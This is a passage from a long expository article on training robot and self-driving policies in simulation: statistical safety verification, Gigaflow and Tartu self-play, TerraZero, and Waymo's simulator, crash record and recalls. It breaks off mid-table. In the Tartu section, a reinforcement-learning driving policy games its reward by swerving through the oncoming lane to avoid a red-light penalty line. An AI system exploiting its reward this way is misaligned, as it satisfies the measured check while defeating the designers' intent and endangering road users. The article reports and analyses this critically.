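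Both real rates were above the guaranteed ones, which is encouraging, but with only 30 runs, the true rate of avoiding collisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. Even if the guarantee holds, the robot could collide in more than a quarter of runs, which is far too many for a home with children. The guarantee is also an average over rooms, so the robot could still crash every time in a particular room.

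The largest assumption in Hsu and colleagues' method is that the real rooms come from the same population as the Lab rooms. Since the Lab was a simulator, this means assuming that the last part of the sim-to-real gap is closed. They used measured robot dynamics and realistic furniture to make the assumption reasonable, and they suggest that companies with large test sites could run the Lab stage on real robots. Dejavu doesn't need this assumption because its evidence comes from the real world, but that evidence covers only the place where its baseline works.

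### Verification inside the simulator

Engineers can also test a finished policy in the simulator over a specified range of conditions. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* makes this part of training. Its method, Curr-ES, trains a policy to handle starting states within a small region, then runs it from random states in that region with random disturbances. The method adds any run that breaks a safety limit to the training set and resumes training. Once the policy passes, the region grows and the process repeats.

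A policy passes if the program finds no failure in enough runs to show, with 99 percent confidence, that failures occur in at most 1 percent of cases. About 459 runs without a failure are enough, because a policy that failed more than 1 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing them all. But if every new attempt allows the same 1 percent chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that some unsafe policy passes grows with the number of attempts. Dejavu's shrinking shares address the same problem.

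The researchers compared the final verified regions with smaller ones they had derived mathematically from a simple linear model. The verified region was 6 times as large for a cart balancing a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. Four standard reinforcement learning methods, all trained with domain randomization, failed verification even on the smaller regions. They broke a safety limit in 3 to 14 percent of cases on the cart and 5 to 48 percent on the drone, although their training rewards had levelled off at similar values. Levelled-off training rewards are therefore weak evidence of safety.

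The verified policies also worked on a real cart and a real drone, including in the wind of a large fan, which made the mathematically certified controller fail on the drone. But verification in simulation did not always carry over. A cart policy that had passed only on the small starting region failed to balance the pole when the team tested it for deployment. The 1 percent limit applies to the simulator's physics and disturbances. The larger region helped because it prepared the policy for more than the conditions the engineers expected.

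Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculated the effect of one specific simplification. Engineers often train a drone's policy in a simulator where the drone tilts instantly to any angle the policy requests. On the full system, a low-level controller has to turn the drone to that angle, and it takes time. If the policy stays safe in the simple simulator with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the full system it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

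1 − δ − L(e₀ + bD) / (1 − k)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, k is the share of that error left after each step, and D limits how much the requested angles change over the run. b describes how much each change adds to the error, and L describes how strongly a wrong angle affects the drone's movement. With δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0, b = 0.1 and D = 1, the guarantee is 95.5 percent for a controller that halves the error at each step and 87.5 percent for one that removes only a tenth of it. Engineers who know these values for their controller can train with a smaller δ to compensate.

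In tests on a simulated drone, the policy left the safe area only when the low-level controller was both slow and poorly damped. With stronger controller settings, it did not fail from any of 100 starting conditions. The formula covers only the delay in tilting and assumes the simple simulator is otherwise exact, so it would not account for wind or a weak motor that both models leave out.

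## Driving policies trained by self-play in simulation

Other road users react to a car's movements, unlike the glass door that ended one of CAD2RL's drone flights. A driver who sees another car edging out may slow down, speed up or swerve, so a driving simulator needs a model of other road users as well as a model of the car.

A simulator can replay recorded traffic, but replayed cars follow their old paths whatever the learner does, so one of them may run into the back of a learner that brakes earlier than the original driver did. In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings react to the learner. Engineers can write rules for the other cars, which then react only in the ways those rules specify. The most widely used rules, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), make each car keep a safe gap to the one ahead.

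Self-play needs no separate rules for the other road users because copies of the policy in training control them. The traffic therefore becomes more skilled as the learner does. Programs that play chess and Go have reached superhuman strength this way. Driving differs from these games because a driver succeeds by fitting in with other road users, who on a real road are not copies of the driver.

### One policy for every road user

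*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that Apple built for very large-scale self-play. Gigaflow represents each road user as a rectangle with a position, heading and speed, and the road as a set of lanes and edges. It produces no camera images. The policy receives the rectangles of up to 20 nearby road users and the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. It then picks one of 12 actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

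A simulated world holds up to 150 road users on one of eight maps, which the program stretches, shears and flips at random. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a series of goals. A single network of about six million parameters controls all of them. It receives each road user's size and handling as input, so it can control cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians.

Agents gain reward by reaching goals and keeping to their lane, and lose it by colliding, running red lights, passing stop signs or accelerating too hard. The program draws the weight of each of these terms at random for each agent and gives the agent its own weights as an input. Suppose that reaching the next goal is worth 0.25, and that waiting at a red light would halve its discounted value. Running the light then gains 0.125 before the penalty. If the road is clear, an agent with a red-light penalty of 0.05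 gets more reward by running the light, while one with a penalty of 0.8 gets more by waiting.

The simulated streets contain cautious drivers, drivers who often run lights, and a few who drive against the traffic. An agent cannot see the other drivers' weights or goals, so it has to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver. This is domain randomization applied to drivers' behaviour instead of friction or lighting.

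The agent is model-free because neither its policy nor its critic predicts the next state. The critic still learned which situations are dangerous, giving low values to a car taking a sharp corner too fast and to a car standing still in front of a moving one. The agent relies on the Gigaflow simulator as its model, and part of that model changes throughout training because the simulated traffic consists of copies of the policy.

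### Ten days of training

One machine with eight GPUs simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour for less than $5 per million km. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days.

Most of this driving is uneventful, and the agent learns little from it. The program therefore discards up to 80 percent of the steps, those in which the action turned out about as well as the critic predicted. The remaining steps contain a larger share of the rare moments when an action was clearly better or worse than predicted.

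Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 90 million km they always did. Merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights took the full 1.6 billion km.

Once the policies very rarely made driving mistakes, programming errors in the simulator could cause most of the remaining collisions and departures from the road. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the bugs they found. For example, some map files had gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes, which the simulator counted as the edge of the road.

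### Three million kilometres between incidents

The fully trained policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents in Gigaflow. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The human and simulated figures are not comparable as measures of safety. The human drivers shared the road with strangers, while every road user in the simulated test was a copy of the same policy. The team also reduced the random noise in the cars' motion, let the agents act more often, and gave them all weights that put safety first, which excluded the reckless drivers present in training. The result measures how well careful copies of one policy drive together under the physics they were trained on.

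The team then tested the policy in three other simulators without further training. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax rebuild short scenes from recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best previous result on all three, although each earlier system specialized in one benchmark.

The policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They reviewed each collision and blamed none on the policy. In nine, another road user appeared inside the outline of the policy's car because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position. In four, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the last two, another vehicle ran a red light.

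In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. By its developers' count, the benchmark's own cars caused about 104 of these, for example by swerving into the policy's car, and about 78 began with the vehicles already in contact or with a pedestrian in the same spot. The developers judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own policy, but they released videos of the collisions so that others could check.

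Both benchmarks are still simulators. Their scenes start from real traffic, but IDM rules then set the other cars' speeds. These cars follow the middle of the lane in nuPlan and the path that a human driver took in Waymax, so no person in either test could react to the policy. Each scenario lasts 8 to 14 seconds and covers under 100 m. All 44,097 Waymax scenarios together therefore cover less than 4,410 km, far too little to check a rate of one incident per 3 million km.

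The CARLA test was partly familiar to the policy because Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked only in simulation, and that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world before applying methods to transfer the policies there.

### A replication in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and hope to use it on a real car in the city. They trained in the open-source simulator PufferDrive on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They tried two kinds of network, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. In eight to ten days on one processor, a Deep Sets network with a memory gathered 630 years of driving experience, while a Transformer without a memory gathered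 57 years.

They then tested both on the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, where the driving score falls if the car doesn't finish a route or breaks a rule.

| Policy | Driving score (of 100) | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% |

The Tartu policies were smaller, had far less experience and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so their low scores don't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong. The replication is useful mainly because Sisask and colleagues watched the failures and worked out what caused many of them.

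### How policies exploit a simulator

Early Tartu policies took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage. PufferDrive did not limit the grip of the tyres, so cornering fast saved time at no cost. The team fixed this by limiting each car's total acceleration to μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity. The highest speed on a curve of radius r is then

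v = √(μgr)

On a curve with a 20-metre radius, a car can hold its path at up to 50 km/h when the friction coefficient μ is 1, and up to 42 km/h when μ is 0.7. A car that enters faster slides wide of the path the policy set. The program draws μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each car and does not give the value to the policy. This range excludes ice and packed snow, which a car in Estonia will meet every winter. Gigaflow prevented unrealistically fast cornering by capping sideways acceleration at 4 metres per second squared.

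A second problem appeared when the policies moved to CARLA, where steering and acceleration respond in a more complicated way than in the training simulator. At first the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Sisask and colleagues then added two hidden multipliers to the training simulator, one for steering and one for acceleration, each drawn between 0.9 and 1.1. A command to steer 10 degrees could then produce anywhere from 9 to 11. Because the multipliers were hidden, a policy had to keep correcting its course based on the result instead of relying on one exact response. With this modest randomization, the policies could drive in CARLA, which suggests that a policy trained without it might handle a real car badly.

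The policies also broke traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues reviewed recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer.

| Violation | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 62% | No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to give way to |
| Stop sign | 24% | The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line |
| Stop sign | 14% | The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation |
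| Red light | 84% | The car had already crossed the line when the light changed |
| Red light | 16% | The car went around the line through the oncoming lane |

Most of the red-light violations occurred because the Tartu simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalized a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

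The last row is a true exploit. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises cars that touch it. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can avoid the penalty by swerving into that lane. The reward was meant to discourage entering the junction on red, but the agent learned only to avoid the line.

The penalty was almost the only reason for the policy to stop at a red light. On a real road, a driver who runs a red light risks a crash, but each light in the Tartu simulator changes at random times, so a red light does not reliably mean that cross traffic has a green one.

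Sisask and colleagues suggest another penalty for driving through a junction on a red light. Giving way at a stop line is harder to reward because they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has done so. Designers can close a loophole once they have seen it, as Degrave and colleagues did when their plasma controller drove unequal currents through two coils, but only if they can define the behaviour they want.

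### Why self-play hides some dangers

The Tartu team built 63 scenarios in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The two would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59 percent of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way, even though it had the right of way. When the team hid the stop lines, the cars behaved the same way in all but one scenario.

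The cars learned a rule for who goes first that differs from the one people use. It works as long as both cars follow it. But a human on the main road expects the other car to wait, so the learned rule could lead to a crash on a real road.

A simpler case shows how a policy can be flawless in self-play but fail with some other drivers. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each must move to its own left or right. They pass safely if both move left or both move right, and they crash otherwise. Self-play rewards either habit equally. If the policy learns to move left, it never crashes against itself but always crashes against drivers who keep right.

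The Tartu policies also relied on others to cooperate. When one policy pulled out to pass a car in CARLA while another vehicle approached, it and the approaching vehicle both braked and neither moved again. Sisask and colleagues found that cars got stuck in 17 percent of the scenarios, either in stand-offs like this or in tight turns. Three of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

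Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator followed fixed paths, so they could not cooperate. The policy treated them inconsistently. It stopped for only 39 percent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car passed behind in 71 percent of cases, stopped in 14 percent and passed in front in 15 percent.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. To measure problems that do not show up in self-play, they tested the policy on 10,000 scenarios, first among its own copies and then among replayed human traffic. They counted a collision as the policy's fault only if its car caused it, since replayed cars can hit it from behind.

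They also tried adding a little human driving data. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. Then they ran self-play with an added penalty:

loss = self-play loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the anchor moves right 90 percent of the time on the narrow road, a policy that moves right 80 percent of the time has a KL of 0.04, and one that does so 10 percent of the time has a KL of 1.76. The penalty therefore favours the human habit when the two habits are otherwise equally good.

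| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions in replayed human traffic | At-fault collisions in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The policy trained by self-play alone collided almost three times as often among replayed people as among copies of itself. Its collisions were also more severe. About 23 percent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 percent for the policy trained with human data. The self-play policy also drove much faster, finishing scenarios in an average of 38 steps instead of 64.

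A policy can become dependent on the habits of any traffic it trains in, not only its partners in self-play. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents against replayed human traffic, the at-fault collision rate in that traffic fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, but it was 0.8 to 1.2 percent when the same agents drove with copies of themselves.

Replayed people do not react to the policy, so even this test is an imperfect substitute for driving on a real road. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault rate of the policies trained with human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues consider it an open question whether results against replayed and rule-based traffic carry over to real roads.

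Gigaflow's randomized rewards are meant to prevent private habits of this kind. The tests in other simulators suggest that they help a good deal, because a policy that could only drive among copies of itself would not have done so well among IDM cars. But the randomization only varies the drivers' rewards, and one network still controls every car. If that network never learned that a main road has priority, none of its drivers, cautious or reckless, will have learned it. SPiDR had the same limit, since it could not add caution for an event that all its simulators omitted.

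Cornelisse and colleagues also question how simple Gigaflow's method is. They count nine separately tuned terms in the reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic, and they consider the tuning laborious and brittle. Half an hour of human driving data supplied some of the same knowledge without that tuning.

### Adding strangers to the traffic

*TerraZero*, from the self-driving software company Applied Intuition, trains a driving policy among copies of itself and other road users that may not share its habits. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Gigaflow's worlds contain only policy-driven road users and motionless obstacles. TerraZero uses real road layouts from several cities and adds cars that follow IDM rules in a cautious, normal or assertive style. It also adds parked vehicles, groups of crashed cars, construction zones, and pedestrians who cross outside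 marked crossings.

TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. Its lead was larger on InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult nuPlan scenes such as accident sites and jaywalking. It scored 70.87 on the official 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner, which was rule-based, scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the added road users, since these scenes resemble ones the policy had practised.

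That explanation also limits what the result proves, because the designers chose hazards similar to those in the test. All of these results come from simulation. TerraZero's traffic lights are also uncoordinated in its default training, as they are in the Tartu simulator.

### Learning from images

Gigaflow, TerraZero and the Tartu simulator all give the policy exact positions. A real car has to find other road users with its sensors, which make mistakes and cannot see through walls. Sisask and colleagues list perfect observation as a basic limitation of their work, and plan to add hidden objects and detection errors.

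Some researchers now run self-play from images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a simple picture of the road from each driver's viewpoint, with vehicles as boxes and lanes as strips. Learning from images by trial and error is very slow, so they worked in three stages:

1. They trained a small teacher policy by self-play on exact positions, as in Gigaflow.
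2. A larger student network then drove all the cars using only the drawn images. In every situation the student reached, the teacher showed what it would have done, and the student learned to copy it.
3. The team adapted the student's vision to real camera images, using real photographs paired with drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the network that plans, so the driving behaviour from self-play stayed the same.

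In tests on a smaller network, learning by copying a teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given level of skill than learning by trial and error from images.

The student was tested in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes photographically. It scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. Its average speed at collision was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator. It did worse than the imitator in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, because it tended to yield to them and get stuck, while the imitator drove fast and sometimes outran them. Rowe and colleagues note that a world of boxes contains no debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes of light. CAD2RL's glass door was a hazard of this sort.

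*Pictura* (2026) describes a policy that learned directly from rendered camera views over 50 billion steps of self-play. Its developers tested it on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, but rendered them in the same simulator. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a teacher trained by self-play in TerraZero to train a camera-based policy without human demonstrations.

### Self-play on public roads

At least one policy trained partly by self-play has driven real cars in traffic. Xiaomi's electric vehicle division reports in *DriveZero* (2026) that it installed a policy called DriveRL on a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. DriveRL received the positions of other vehicles from the car's detection software. Its training simulations started from Xiaomi's driving logs, and copies of the policy controlled some of the surrounding vehicles while rules or recordings controlled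 the rest. Xiaomi also randomized the simulator extensively and mixed in the imperfect output of real detection software, which addresses one of the obstacles the Tartu team identified.

The account of the road tests includes no mileage or incident figures, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how safe the policy is. Waymo, by contrast, publishes safety data for its commercial robotaxis.

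Xiaomi's engineers used self-play for the road version because rule-based and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do. Self-play helped little on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's other cars, which follow IDM rules, so interacting more naturally does not raise the score. If they are right, the standard tests cannot measure the main advantage of self-play, and evidence for it must come from tests with real people.

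DriveRL has an optional mode that looks ahead before acting. The program samples up to 64 actions from the policy and simulates each for five steps, assuming that other vehicles keep turning and accelerating at constant rates. It replaces the policy's top-ranked action only if another scores better by a set margin. In this mode, the program is a carried model, which the agent uses for each decision. Looking ahead raised the average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57. The forecast of other vehicles is much cruder than the traffic in training, and the engineers kept it short because it could not represent longer interactions.

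PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company trains its self-driving truck system in simulated highway traffic where, for example, 60 percent of the vehicles try to change lanes at the same time. The company also trained the system on more than 7 million miles of human driving. On the truck, the system proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer called Guardrails rejects those that fail collision checks or break other basic limits. PlusAI says the system's safety is moving beyond human capability, but it gives no crash figures to support this.

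## Waymo: simulated miles, road miles and recalls

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the kind of crash figures that Xiaomi and PlusAI do not. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The software has driven far more miles in simulation. Waymo's record shows how a system that relies heavily on a simulator behaves among real people over a long period, but not what simulator training achieves alone, because the software learns from both kinds of driving.

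### What the simulator does

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) reports that the company found replayed recordings insufficient, so it practises in closed-loop simulation. One example is a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, which is rare and dangerous to stage on a real road.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in the simulator and learns from rewards and penalties through reinforcement learning. An AI system called the Critic reviews whole stretches of driving for danger, broken traffic laws and discomfort, whereas the plasma controller's critic estimated the value of single actions. Waymo's Critic reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

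The outer loop starts with the fleet's logs from the road. The Critic searches them for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better response to each event and trains the software on it. Waymo then tests the new version in the simulator before deciding whether to release it. Waymo relied heavily on recordings of human drivers before the fleet had driven so far on its own. Neither account quantifies how much of the software's skill comes from each source.

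Tens of billions of simulated miles are at least 50 times the distance the fleet had driven on the road. But distance is a poor measure of how much an agent learns in a simulator, because most simulated driving is as uneventful as it was in Gigaflow.

Waymo's driver is also not strictly model-free, because part of a world model runs in the car. This component predicts what other road users will do. One of the recalls described below began with a change to these predictions.

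### Generating scenes that the fleet never recorded

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes for its simulator. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary video doesn't contain these measurements.

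Engineers decide what goes into a hand-written simulator such as Gigaflow or FGE. The Waymo World Model instead learned from video how scenes look and change, so it can generate a tornado or an elephant without anyone programming either.

The World Model can also fill in views that the cameras never recorded, whereas a reconstruction of a recorded drive breaks down when the simulated route moves too far from the original one. For example, if a Waymo car waited for an oncoming van at a narrow gap, engineers might want to know whether it could safely have gone first. Simulating that requires views of the street that the cameras would have captured only if the car had gone first.

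Engineers control the model in three ways. They can give it the car's driving actions, which is how they would test the van example. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo considers these conversions the most realistic scenes because they start from real footage.

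This could help with hazards like the glass door that CAD2RL's drone hit. An engineer could now request a glass door by describing it in a sentence, but would have to think of it first. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of such systems, argues in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard.

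### Checking a generated flood

An engineer can check the friction value in a hand-written simulator against a measurement from a real road. A generated scene has no such value, so the engineer has to compare the scene itself with reality. This is possible for ordinary driving. Waabi, another self-driving company, runs paired tests that compare how its system drives in simulation and in the real world, and it reports a realism score of 99.7 percent. Waymo told Axios that its model has the highest realism to date on internal benchmarks, but it has not published a comparable score.

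The World Model is useful mainly because it generates events the fleet has never recorded, such as tornadoes, so Waymo can't check those simulations against its own recordings. Koopman asked, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths.

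Their concern matters most for the consequences of an action. One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. To train a driver on that scene, the simulator would need to accurately model how the water looks, how deep it is, whether a lidar pulse returns from its surface and when a car stalls in it. A driver that crossed simulated floods unharmed would learn that floods are safe. Engineers can avoid some of this by penalizing the car for entering water at all, as Degrave and colleagues did with coil currents near zero. But the simulated water must still look realistic enough for the car to recognize water on a real road.

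About two months after that demonstration, on April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not cross. Waymo described the event in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded that the permanent remedy was still in development. The demonstration shows only that the simulator could generate a flood, and Waymo has not said whether it had trained its cars on simulated floods.

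### A separate check in the car

In addition to training, Waymo relies on a separate AI-based system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The system blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls it the onboard validation layer and describes it as non-negotiable for expanding driverless service safely. Zhang and colleagues' drone had a broadly similar filter. Waymo does not report how often the layer blocks a path or how many crashes it has prevented.

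In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai explains why the company uses a validation layer to check its AI driver. He says even the largest AI models still make things up, and a driving mistake can't be undone. Waymo therefore opposes using one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers could not easily find out why it made a decision. However, the validation layer also uses learned components, including reinforcement learning, so it may share some of the driver's blind spots.

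Waymo's last lesson from its first 200 million miles is that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles." It argues that billions of simulated miles, or miles with a person supervising, can miss situations that arise only when the car drives alone. This view suits Waymo commercially, since few companies have driven as far without a human driver. But Waymo also has reason to promote its simulator, so its admission that simulation is not enough deserves some weight.

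### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and human crashes from police records. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes per million miles through June 2026, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
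|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and should have had nine, its rate would still be about 85 percent below the human rate. Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes, about half the expected 169.

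*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, sets out the method and covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study found 85 percent fewer serious injuries, so the advantage has held up as the distance has grown almost fivefold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars crash less often. The institute notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outside researchers depend on the mileage figures Waymo chooses to publish.

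The human group in the comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive people on the same measure. None of the cities gets much snow. The human figures leave out freeways, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer there.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on city streets is strong. The simulator is not the only reason, because the record also depends on lidar, detailed maps, the validation layer, human assistants who answer the car's questions, and Waymo's choices about where and when to drive. A low average injury rate also doesn't rule out a particular situation that the cars handle badly every time. The crash figures also leave out traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

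### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. One car in Atlanta stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

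Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

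Each part of this behaviour is reasonable in other situations. For example, a car that blocks a bus should usually move. The software gave the wrong rule priority. Waymo's engineers identified the mistake in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and filed the recall in December. Because Waymo owns every car, a recall of its robotaxi software mostly involves paperwork and an update.

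The violations continued, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

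That finding shows the fix did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was longer, so more incidents could have happened later even if they had become less frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

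At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on its side of the road. It sent Waymo's remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five human drivers passed the same bus. Better simulator training of the driving software would not have corrected the assistant's answer, though it might have made the query unnecessary.

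### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated 3,871 vehicles in June and began returning to freeways on June 25.

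Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day unless the cones were badly placed. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Average crash rates don't show this risk, which grows with the size of the fleet.

The June fix did not end the closed-lane incidents either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. It filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still developing a remedy in late November. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

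Waymo filed another recall on the same day for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company traced it to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update by November 6. In August, it had used police hand signals to illustrate what its vision-language model does. The model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes and passes hints to the driving software. The car in the collision apparently understood the officer's signals, but it also had to remember them while its view was blocked.

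### What would show whether the simulator failed

The public record does not show whether Waymo had simulated these situations beforehand, so the failures do not prove that its simulator was wrong. Its recall filings describe what the cars did and what the updates changed, but they do not mention simulation or explain why the validation layer, which checks paths against traffic laws, let cars pass stopped school buses.

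Waymo could settle the question by publishing what its tests contained when it approved each version of the software. It has published the twelve criteria it applies before a release, in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). For the August 2025 release, the test records would point to one of these explanations:

| Before the release | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
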